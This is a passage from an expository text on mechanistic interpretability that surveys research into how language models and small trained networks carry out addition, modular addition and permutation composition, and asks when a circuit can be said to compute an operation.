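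The mirroring condition therefore requires more than the word "computes" ordinarily means. In the ordinary sense, a circuit computes addition only if its answers match addition over some range that we can specify without listing what it has stored, and a complete table meets this requirement. Shared transitions are required for a different claim, that the circuit computes addition by a general procedure. The late network has these shared transitions, unlike the complete table.

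Generality also comes in degrees. One way to measure it is to damage part of the mechanism and count how many answers change. Overwriting one cell of a table changes one answer, while removing a circle from the late network changes its scores for nearly every sum. Language models contain parts of both kinds and many in between.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, none of which had been specially trained in arithmetic. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers over others, rather than "robust algorithms" or "memorization".

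In Llama 3 8B, one neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It helps with 226 − 68 = 158 but can't produce the answer alone. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would be raised by both. A third that did the same for numbers from 140 to 160 would single out 158. None of these rules adds or subtracts, although each covers many problems and so is more general than a cell in a table.

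Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for good performance. They assigned 91 per cent of these neurons to types of rule identified from when neurons were active. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. For individual problems, removing the neurons whose rules applied lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with other rules.

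Pythia-6.9B's training history also looks different from the addition network's. Its rules built up gradually and already accounted for most of its arithmetic at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint where it did arithmetic well. The researchers found no earlier mechanism that the rules replaced.

These experiments show that the neurons matter and that each matters mostly where its rule applies, but they provide less evidence about whether the rules belong to a larger structure. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the types themselves, and a neuron that is part of a circle could easily look like a separate rule. For example, a neuron that is active for every fifth number fits both descriptions.

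### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that there is a larger structure. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively. In each model, the activations for a number a are close to a combination of a straight line, along which position grows with a, and four circles, on which the numbers repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle make a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the combination with four circles a helix.

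This structure suits ordinary addition because adding 7 to a number moves it the same distance along the line and turns it through the same angle on each circle, wherever it starts. The numbers 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle, because the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 100, but they are at different points on the line.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on sums in which the first number was wrong, then replaced that number's activations. Substituting the full activations for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 on average, at the layer where this worked best. Substituting only the right number's position on the fitted helix, which takes nine numbers to specify, raised it by 7.21. Using the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it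 by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. In three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation, so the activations probably contain structure that the helix doesn't capture.

The swaps show that the helix preserves most of the information GPT-J uses about a number. Like swapped embeddings in the addition network, they can't show whether it adds by turning or looks up answers in a table. The state just before the answer is better evidence. At some layers, a helix for a + b, again with nine numbers, reproduced that state's effect on the answer better than the 27 directions of greatest variation. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J builds this helix in layers 14 to 18 and reads the answer from it in later layers, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that produces it from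 the helices for a and b. In terms of the mirroring equation, they identified vehicles for the addends and the sum but not how the transition between them works.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit the helix account. In a post with the same title as the paper, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni reports that 45.7 per cent of the model's wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were exactly 10 too high. If we weight the four circles equally, the right answer scores 4, an answer off by 10 scores 3.81, and one off by 1 scores 1.12. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if the model used a memorised table, but we would expect it if the model used rules about last digits, so we can't use the errors to decide between the helix and the heuristics.

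### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined the missing step by studying how Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers and how it answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They traced both to layer 18, where 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, do most of the adding. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. When the researchers instead removed all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy was still 86 per cent.

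The neurons fall into groups, one for each of six circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses 6 + 8 as an example. Each circle registers only the remainder after division by its period:

- modulo 2, 0 + 0 = 0
- modulo 5, 1 + 3 = 4
- modulo 10, 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4.

Each circle mirrors addition modulo its own period, as the dial does modulo 5. These three results show only that the answer ends in 4, so the larger circles are needed to distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. The small circles make the right answer stand out more from the others, as the extra circles did in the addition network. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons for period 2, which separate odd from even, some of the probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

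Llama's neurons also have a simple way to multiply, an operation that was hard to explain in the smaller addition network. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies one by a function of the other. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through the first sum and the other through the second. The outputs of all the neurons for period 5 add up to an arrow that points to the correct remainder on that circle.

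Llama also arranges the months themselves in a circle, with August opposite February. This circle has exactly the geometry of addition modulo 12, but the experiments indicate that Llama does not add six months to August by moving halfway around it. At the position where Llama produces its answer, the researchers could not reliably detect a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 has combined the two numbers. When they transferred the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" to a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they transferred them the other way, it answered 14, or sometimes 114, which has the same position on all six circles. The transferred activations also differed between 9 and 21, although both lead to September.

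Llama therefore adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to a month. An observer who relied on geometric mirroring alone would have named the wrong relation, because the circle of months matches addition modulo 12 but Llama does not use it to add. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", but in 63 per cent of transfers from questions it had got wrong, the activations still produced the correct sum (30 in this example), so in those cases the error came after the addition.

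Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama converts a sum to a month. They also had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to steer the model's answers by changing positions on them. Goodfire calls its causal account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. A later study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), found that further training of the same model sharpened its existing base-10 circles, which suggests that the circles are a stable part of how the model handles numbers.

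The 28 neurons also narrow the disagreement with Nikankin and colleagues. One of the neurons for period 2 is active when an even number and an odd number add up to an odd one, and on its own it looks just like a heuristic. But the neurons in each group jointly produce a position on a circle, which the description as a heuristic leaves out. The circles are therefore the better account of this layer of Llama. Other layers, models and operations may still rely on rules that don't combine in this way.

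### Two partial answers to 36 + 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path combines approximate values, such as "about 40" with "about 60" and "about 36" with "about 57", and arrives at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. If someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, so its explanation is poor evidence of what its circuit computes.

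The last-digit path preserves addition exactly, but only modulo 10. A review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes part of this path as a "lookup table" feature, which is active for inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes outputs ending in 5. The feature works like one cell in a ten-by-ten table, and it applies to all 100 sums of a number below 100 that ends in 6 and one that ends in 9, such as 36 + 59 and 86 + 19. A part can therefore be a table entry and still belong to a fairly general procedure.

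The approximate path does not preserve addition exactly. If we round to the nearest ten, 34 + 34 becomes 30 + 30, which is 60, but the true sum of 68 rounds to 70. Reading the states as ranges of numbers avoids this error but is less precise. A number from 35 to 44 plus a number from 55 to 64 lies between 90 and 108, and both 95 and 105 end in 5, so the path needs a closer estimate to choose between them. The estimate of 92 correctly gives 95, the nearest number that ends in 5, but an estimate of 88 would have given 85.

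When only part of a mechanism mirrors addition, we have to apply the condition to each part separately and name the relation that part preserves. Claude's last-digit path computes addition modulo 10, and its approximate path at best computes a rough version of addition. Neither path alone computes addition, but the circuit containing both does wherever the estimate is close enough. That circuit can also have step-by-step mirroring, even though only its last state stands for the exact sum. Its steps must match operations on estimates and last digits, and the final step must match choosing the number that fits both.

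Accuracy does not show how much of a mechanism mirrors addition. A complete addition table always gives the right answer but has no shared steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 98 per cent of their sums correctly and GPT-J only 80.5 per cent, but that the helix for a + b fitted GPT-J considerably better. They suspect that Llama combines several methods.

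## Modular addition circuits that do not add angles

Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on sums modulo 113 placed its numbers on circles and added their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that some accurate networks also place numbers on circles but do not add their angles. These networks instead average the points for the two numbers being added, which produces a point inside the circle. The researchers call this procedure the Pizza and the one that adds angles the Clock.

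"The Clock and the Pizza" compares two designs of small transformer trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59, and includes only networks that answered every held-out sum correctly. The first design had ordinary attention, in which the weight a head gives to one number can depend on the other. In the second, the attention weights were constant, so the network could do little more than add the two embeddings together before passing them to its neurons. The Clock algorithm requires multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b, which constant attention cannot do.

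### Averaging two points

As before, let w be the angle between the points for consecutive numbers on a circle. Let m = w(a + b)/2, which is half the summed angle, and d = w(a − b)/2, which is half the difference. The number a then sits at the angle m + d and b at m − d. Two standard identities add their coordinates:

cos(m + d) + cos(m − d) = 2 cos m cos d

sin(m + d) + sin(m − d) = 2 sin m cos d.

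Dividing by 2 gives the average of the two points:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the second pair of brackets is a point on the rim at half the sum of the angles. The factor in front sets the average's distance from the centre, and if it is negative, the average lies on the opposite side of the centre from that point.

On a clock face with 12 numbers, for example, 2 and 4 sit at 60 and 120 degrees, so their average is at 90 degrees, 0.87 of the way to the rim. The average of 1 and 5 is also at 90 degrees, but only halfway to the rim. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 (modulo 12), and their average is at 270 degrees. All three averages lie on one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices, hence the name.

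To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Doubling 90 gives 180 degrees, where 6 sits, and doubling 270 gives 540, which is the same place. One way to do this uses the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, with an error of at most 0.17. Neurons that replace negative totals with 0 can easily produce absolute values, because one neuron can pass on x when it is positive and another can pass on −x. The resulting score for a candidate answer c is approximately

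|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor is the same for every c, so it changes by how much the top answer on a circle outscores the others, but not which answer is on top.

### When a circle goes blind

On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so the average of their positions is at the centre. The average for 2 and 8 is also at the centre, so it can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some come close. The main Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied had circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. The table shows what happens to 5 + 3 on each circle.

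| Frequency | Angle between 5 and 3 | Distance of their average from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.6° | 0.949 |
| 17 | 152.5° | 0.237 |
| 44 | 176.9° | 0.027 |

For 5 + 3, the right answer, 8, scores 0.027 on the circle for frequency 44. That is only 0.00015 more than the closest wrong answers, a margin any small disturbance could reverse. If the three circles have equal weight, 8 scores 1.21 in total, and the best wrong answers, 29 and 46, score 1.08. For 4 + 4, the two points coincide on every circle, so 8 scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1.94. The network gets both sums right, but by a much smaller margin for 5 + 3.

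When the researchers kept only one circle in the embedding, the network answered 32.8 per cent of sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular values of a − b. With three circles, it answered 91.4 per cent correctly in one test and 99.7 per cent in another, perhaps because the tests kept different circles. A Clock network with three circles was perfectly accurate.

The Pizza network also had a weaker companion circle for each main circle, with steps twice as large. On the clock face, this companion would put both 1 and 7 at 60 degrees. The opposite point, 240 degrees, is where their sum, 8, sits on the first circle. Likewise, 2 and 8 would both move to 120 degrees, and the opposite point, 300 degrees, is where 10 sits on the first circle. The companion is therefore most useful for the pairs that the first circle cannot handle. The companions had little effect on the finished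 network's answers, and the researchers suspect that they mattered more early in training.

### Two measures

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to classify networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. If a network uses only the average of the two embeddings, the same change to either has the same effect, and the measure is 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's embedding, so the two effects can differ. Distance irrelevance measures how little the scores of correct answers depend on a − b. It is low for the Pizza, where those scores depend mostly on a − b.

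The network with constant attention had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while the network with ordinary attention had values of 0.33 and 0.85. Gradient symmetricity is not very informative about constant attention, because a network that adds the embeddings at the start will respond almost identically to a small change in either one, whatever it does next. Comparing the scores with the two formulas was a more direct check. When the researchers isolated each circle of the constant-attention network in turn, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

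The researchers then mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. One-layer networks with circles mostly used the Pizza when attention was nearly constant and the Clock when it was nearly ordinary. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched to the Clock. After several tries, the researchers found a very wide network with fully ordinary attention that met their definition of a Pizza. They also think some networks use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

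Many accurate networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed the test for circles. The test is strict and may reject slightly irregular circles. But some of the networks that failed arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which suggests that input-output mirroring doesn't require circles.

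### Does averaging mirror addition?

The Pizza gives correct answers, so it has input-output mirroring, and its embeddings have the same geometric mirroring as the Clock's. The averaged point is harder to judge, because its position depends on a − b as well as on a + b.

Suppose each sum has its own line through the centre, and every point on that line stands for that sum. Modulo 59, no pair's average falls exactly on the centre, so every average stands for the right sum and the equation for mirroring holds. This interpretation ignores distance from the centre, which the condition permits because it allows several vehicles per item. Modulo 12, the equation would fail, because 12 of the 144 ordered pairs have their average at the centre. Those pairs have six different sums, and one state cannot stand for all of them.

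The Pizza also arguably mirrors addition step by step. On a circle of 59 numbers, each of these lines passes through exactly one number, which is half the sum. Half of 8 is 4, and half of 9 is 34, because 34 + 34 = 68, which is 9 modulo 59. Averaging therefore takes a and b to half their sum, and the next step doubles it. Both steps match operations on numbers, although neither adds two angles. At a finer grain, the mirroring fails for both circuits, because neither the Pizza's separate absolute values nor the Clock's separate products stand for numbers.

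A stricter condition would require all states that stand for the same item to have the same later effects. An ideal Clock would pass, but a single Pizza circle would fail because 5 + 3 and 4 + 4 produce different scores for 8. This condition seems too strict for trained networks, where almost no two states have exactly the same effects. But it does identify a real difference between the two circuits. Addition gives no reason why 5 + 3 should be more prone to error than 4 + 4, so an explanation of the network's errors has to mention a − b.

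These errors also support the use condition. A single circle fails near the centre, where the lines for different sums converge and the averaged point corresponds less clearly to one sum. Success therefore depends on how well the state separates the sums. An experimenter could test this further by moving every average to the same distance from the centre without changing its direction. If the network works as described, it should then compute 5 + 3 as reliably as 4 + 4.

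### How the neurons double an angle

The formula with two absolute values shows that neurons can double an angle, but real networks use hundreds of neurons to do this. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how these neurons work together in a network with constant attention.

Nearly every neuron in their main network responds mainly to one frequency. Each neuron has a preferred direction on that frequency's circle. When the average lies within 90 degrees of that direction, the neuron becomes active and raises the scores of answers near twice the direction. For example, if the average is at 90 degrees, neurons with preferred directions of 80, 90 and 100 degrees all raise the scores of answers near 160, 180 and 200 degrees, and the combined score is highest at 180.

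With infinitely many neurons spread evenly over all directions, this sum would become an integral. Let ReLU be the operation that replaces negative numbers with 0, and let φ run through a full turn. Then

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

The right side is the Clock's score times a constant. Multiplying both sides by the average's distance from the centre gives the Pizza's score. A real network approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one for each neuron. For the four main frequencies, the approximation was off by only 3 to 5 per cent. From the weights alone, without running the network on every pair, Yip and colleagues could guarantee an error below 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. That guarantee is loose, but observing the network's answers would not provide one.

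They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 neurons. For each main frequency in each of those 100 networks, they measured the error of the approximation, which was below 10 per cent in 82 per cent of cases.

The scores of the main network were puzzling at first. Although it had constant attention, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of their variance and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. The explanation is that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This response adds a term proportional to

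−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)).

When a and b are nearly opposite, the main signal is weak, but cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the extra term favours the right answer. The companion circles have the same effect. Without the extra term, the factor multiplying the Clock's score ranges from 0 to 1. If the extra term were half as strong as the main one, the factor would stay between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair. A network can therefore begin by averaging and still produce scores much like those of a network that adds angles, so anyone who compared only the scores with the formulas would misidentify the procedure.

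### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza carry out the same algorithm in different ways. The researchers model this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number within a certain range can be identified from its remainders for suitable divisors. For instance, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

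A prime modulus such as 59 has no suitable divisors, so the networks use a looser version. A neuron responds when the answer belongs to a group of numbers that are close together on the circle for that neuron's frequency. Different frequencies order the numbers differently around the circle, so they produce different groups. With enough frequencies, only the right answer belongs to every group whose neuron responds.

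The researchers trained transformers and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers, and fitted the formula

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

to the input of each neuron in the first layer, where φ₁ and φ₂ are constants for that neuron. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons with their fitted formulas and keep perfect accuracy. The formula adds a wave in a to a wave in b, as averaging does, while Nanda and colleagues had described their neurons with products. Products did appear in the later layers of the deeper transformers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers proved that so few are enough to separate the right answer from the others. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding were an exception, since they used every available frequency, and the researchers don't know why.

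McCracken and colleagues aptly compare their algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. But they acknowledge that their theorem about groups of nearby numbers holds for any neuron whose response is a wave, so finding the algorithm in a network takes little more than finding waves at several frequencies. Two networks can therefore share the algorithm even if they combine a and b in different steps.

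### Discs and tori

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention have equivalent geometry, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their argument starts from the formula for a neuron's input. If φ₁ and φ₂ have the same value φ in each neuron, we can rewrite it as

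cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

The two sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average. All the neurons for one frequency then depend only on these two numbers, and the network's states fill a disc. If φ₁ and φ₂ are unrelated, the neurons keep all four coordinates of the two points, and the states form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one angle for a and another for b.

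The researchers tested four designs, all with modulus 59: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, networks that add the two embeddings, and networks that join them into one longer list. According to their appendix, they trained 703 networks of each design, though the main text can be read as 703 in all. They also downloaded and examined the original Clock and Pizza networks. For a typical frequency in each of these downloaded networks, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the neurons' inputs, as they would for a disc. In the networks they trained, most neurons in both kinds of transformer responded most strongly when a and b were equal or close, as one would expect if φ₁ and φ₂ nearly match.

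The design that places the embeddings side by side instead had states that formed a torus, with about a quarter of the variance along each of four directions. Its neurons responded about equally whatever the difference between a and b, so it had no blind spot for opposite numbers. A further experiment, with 100 networks for each design and depth, counted the holes in the shapes formed by the states. In the other three designs, the shape usually changed from a disc to a circle over several layers, while in this one it changed directly from a torus to a circle.

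Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all four designs approximate one map from a torus to a circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of the point for a, and x₃ and x₄ are those of the point for b. The right side contains the same products as the identities for adding angles. On this hypothesis, the designs differ only in the shapes of their intermediate representations.

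Much of this follows from undisputed facts. If a and b each lie on a circle, the possible pairs form a torus. If the outputs also form a circle and the network is accurate, it must send each pair to the point for its sum, as the map does. Sharing the map is therefore close to input-output mirroring, with circles for both the inputs and the outputs. The more informative result is that so many networks with ordinary attention form a disc as an intermediate representation, where the Clock would have formed a circle.

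Even so, a shared disc doesn't establish a shared mechanism. The original Clock network had a gradient symmetricity of only 0.33, so nudges to its two embeddings had quite different effects. The network can treat the two embeddings differently even when its states for real pairs lie on a disc, because a nudge to one embedding can also change the attention weights. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two measures with every combination of inputs and answer, neither measure always separated constant from ordinary attention. But by their statistics, the two designs still differed strongly in gradient symmetricity, and both were far from networks that simply add the embeddings. Some first-layer neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention also contained a Clock-like term. In the related *Unifying* paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that both designs contain both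 patterns, with sums in the first layer and products later, which fits this evidence better than the claim that the Clock does not occur.

### Attacking the circles

Researchers can also use the geometry to predict how to make these networks fail. The 2026 study *Attacking the Representation Manifold* examined adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a network's input or internal state chosen to cause a wrong answer. On the torus, a perturbation can move a number's point around its circle or change the point's distance from the centre. The researchers predicted that efficient attacks would act on the frequencies the network uses.

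The researchers tested this with a standard attack that uses full knowledge of the network's weights to search for damaging perturbations. The successful perturbations were concentrated on the network's own frequencies, although the search did not require this. Attacks restricted to those frequencies did about as well as unrestricted ones. The more frequencies two networks shared, the better an attack designed for one tended to work on the other. Training networks to resist attacks made them use more frequencies.

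The transfer of attacks between networks is the most useful of these results for the use condition, because the researchers could predict it from the circles two networks shared. But the attacks, like the removal of whole frequencies, don't show that the networks use the order of the numbers around a circle.

The attacks also do not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. An experimenter could distinguish them by adding a vector to the embedding of a and subtracting the same vector from the embedding of b, which leaves their average unchanged. A network that uses only the average would give the same scores as before, while one that multiplies coordinates or keeps the two points separate would generally give different scores. Gradient symmetricity already measures the effect of very small changes of this kind, and the networks differ in it. The same circles and the same correspondence with addition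 are therefore compatible with more than one mechanism. How many mechanisms we count depends on whether we compare only the circles at both ends or also how a network responds to changes in the states between them.

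## Networks that compose permutations and other operations

A network that averages two points, as the Pizza does, discards the order of the two numbers. This is fine for addition, because a + b equals b + a, but not for rearranging objects, where the order of the steps can change the result.

### Parity and cosets

Suppose three objects lie in a row in the order ABC. A permutation rearranges whatever lies in the three places. Of the six permutations, one changes nothing, three swap the objects in two places, and two move every object one place to the right or left, with the object at the end moving to the other end. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Doing the same swaps in the other order gives CAB.

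Composing two permutations means doing one after the other, and the result is always one of the same six. Each permutation can also be undone by one of the six. Mathematicians call a set of operations with these properties a group.

Any permutation can be built from swaps. The number of swaps may vary, but for a given permutation it is either always even or always odd, and the permutation is called even or odd accordingly. The composition of two permutations is even if both are even or both are odd, and odd otherwise. Parity therefore mirrors composition, since the parities of two permutations determine the parity of their composition, although it discards everything else about the permutations.

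Other labels fail this test, such as the cosets of the subgroup that contains only "change nothing" and "swap the first two places". Each coset consists of the permutations we get by doing some fixed permutation and then each member of the subgroup. Since swapping the first two places never affects the last one, each coset contains the two permutations that leave a particular object last. "Swap the last two" and "move right" have the same label because both leave B last, but composing them with themselves or each other gives permutations that do not all have the same label.

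| First step | Second step | Result | Last object |
|---|---|---|---|
| swap the last two | swap the last two | ABC | C |
| swap the last two | move right | BAC | C |
| move right | swap the last two | CBA | A |
| move right | move right | BCA | A |

Both steps have the label "B last" in every row, so no rule that uses only these labels could give the right answer. We can still predict part of the result by labeling the two steps differently. C ends up last exactly when the first step puts C in the place whose object the second step moves to last. The permutations that put C in a given place also form a coset of the same subgroup, but with the members of the subgroup done first. When the two ways of forming cosets give the same cosets, as they do for the even permutations, the subgroup is normal and its labels compose. With five or more objects, the even permutations are the only normal subgroup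 apart from the whole group and the subgroup containing only "change nothing".

### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to compose the 120 permutations of five objects. The network has separate embeddings for the two inputs and a hidden layer of 128 neurons that replace negative totals with 0, and it outputs a score for each possible answer. The researchers concluded that the network turns permutations into matrices and multiplies them.

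With three objects, we can picture this by putting the places at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every permutation is then a turn or a reflection of the triangle, which a 2 by 2 matrix can describe. If M(x) is the matrix for x, and xy means doing y and then x,

M(x)M(y) = M(xy).

Rotations in the modular addition network satisfy the same kind of equation. To score a candidate answer z, the network would multiply M(xy) by the inverse of M(z) and take the trace of the product, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The right answer scores 2 and the others score 0 or −1. For five objects, the corresponding matrices are 4 by 4, and the right answer scores 4 while no wrong answer scores more than 2.

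In the main network, the traces of these 4 by 4 matrices and the single number, 1 or −1, that records parity together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. The embeddings used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, 16 for the entries of the matrix and one for parity. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrix for the product almost exactly from the hidden activations. Removing it from the activations raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

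These results show that the network needs information equivalent to the product's matrix. They don't show how the neurons obtain it, and the researchers worked out the multiplication step only for parity.

### Detecting cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on permutations of five and six objects. Apart from parity, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication, and they concluded that the neurons detect cosets.

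A three-object example shows how this could work. The three places have heights 1, 0 and −1. The first step puts C in place p, and the second step moves the object in place q to the last place. One neuron computes the height of q minus the height of p. The difference is 0 when p and q are the same place, which means C ends up last. If the difference is positive, C is not last, and the neuron lowers the scores of all arrangements that have C last. The neuron does not activate when the difference is negative, so other neurons must cover those cases. With five objects there are 25 combinations of an object and a place, and together they single out one permutation.

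For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched all the subgroups for one whose cosets explained its inputs. In 228 networks, over 99.2 per cent of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and for most of these the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the overall variation. When they removed the neurons that failed this test, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks that compose permutations of five objects.

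Stander and colleagues also tested the cancellation. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100 per cent, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. They then changed the neurons to output the absolute value of a negative total instead of 0, so that a neuron would output 0 only when its inputs cancelled. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement, and they argue that the matrix account does not.

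They can also explain why the scores follow the traces. For the 4 by 4 matrices, the trace that compares two permutations is the number of objects they put in the same place, minus one. A network that counts how many objects a candidate puts in the same place as the right answer will therefore produce scores that look like traces, without multiplying matrices.

### One circuit under two descriptions

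*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two accounts describe different aspects of the same neurons. The permutations that send C to the same corner of the triangle form a coset, so the height of that corner is the same throughout the coset. The height is also a weighted sum of the entries of the permutation's matrix, so a neuron that receives it fits both accounts.

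The missing structure is a set B of vectors that the matrices rearrange among themselves. For three objects, these are the triangle's corners, and for five they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Let a be a fixed direction, and let ReLU again replace negative numbers with 0. The score for z is then

−Σ bᵀM(z)b′ ReLU[bᵀM(x)a − aᵀM(y)b′],

summed over all pairs of vectors b and b′ in B. The expression in square brackets subtracts two heights along a. If xy takes b′ to b, the heights are equal and the term disappears. Otherwise the term may be active, and it then counts against any z that takes b′ to b. The right answer escapes all these penalties.

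With three objects and the heights 1, 0 and −1, this takes nine neurons. For every pair of input permutations, the right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1. Wu and colleagues prove that the scores of an ideal circuit depend only on how the candidate answer differs from the right one.

Their account also explains why networks trained to compose permutations of five objects tend to learn one set of 4 by 4 matrices rather than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the first set of matrices and ten for the second, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

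To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights without trying every input. They applied it to 100 networks trained on five objects. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks, and it ran about three times faster than checking every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks, many of which lacked some pairs of vectors or used different directions a in different neurons. The program based only on cosets gave no guarantee for any network, and the matrix account described the multiplication step too vaguely to yield a useful guarantee.

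As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program's assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. But they also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method as described, and got similar results. The interventions are therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than they first seemed.

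In 2026 an experimenter tried to distinguish between the accounts using two groups of 104 elements that have the same traces but different subgroups. A probe found no information about cosets beyond what the matrices in use already supplied. The full matrices explained somewhat more of the scores than the traces alone did. This difference was larger for one group, but the experimenter had predicted it would be larger for the other.

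This test can't distinguish between the accounts. The probe covered only normal subgroups, but the coset circuits for permutations, apart from parity, use subgroups that are not normal. Also, if Wu and colleagues are right, a coset detector is made from matrix entries, so finding no extra information about cosets is not evidence against coset detectors.

### Computing a product without multiplying

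A circuit can compute the composition of two permutations without multiplying matrices, although either result can be called a "product". The mirroring equation requires only that the circuit's transition take states for x and y to a state for xy. The nine-neuron circuit meets this requirement because its hidden state determines the right answer for every pair.

Its individual steps mirror something else. The neuron described above compares where the first step puts C with the place from which the second step fills the last place. To state this as a homomorphism, we need separate interpretations for the two inputs and the output:

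I₃(g(v1, v2)) = f(I₁(v1), I₂(v2)).

Here I₁ and I₂ give places, f tests whether they are the same, and I₃ indicates whether C is last. A single neuron satisfies the condition only in part, because it is also inactive for negative totals, but a pair of neurons with opposite signs satisfies it fully.

Using three interpretations makes the condition easier to meet, so the argument that the network carries out a real procedure depends on its neurons being shared. Each of the nine neurons takes part in the calculation for all 36 pairs of permutations, whereas a cell in a lookup table is used for only one pair.

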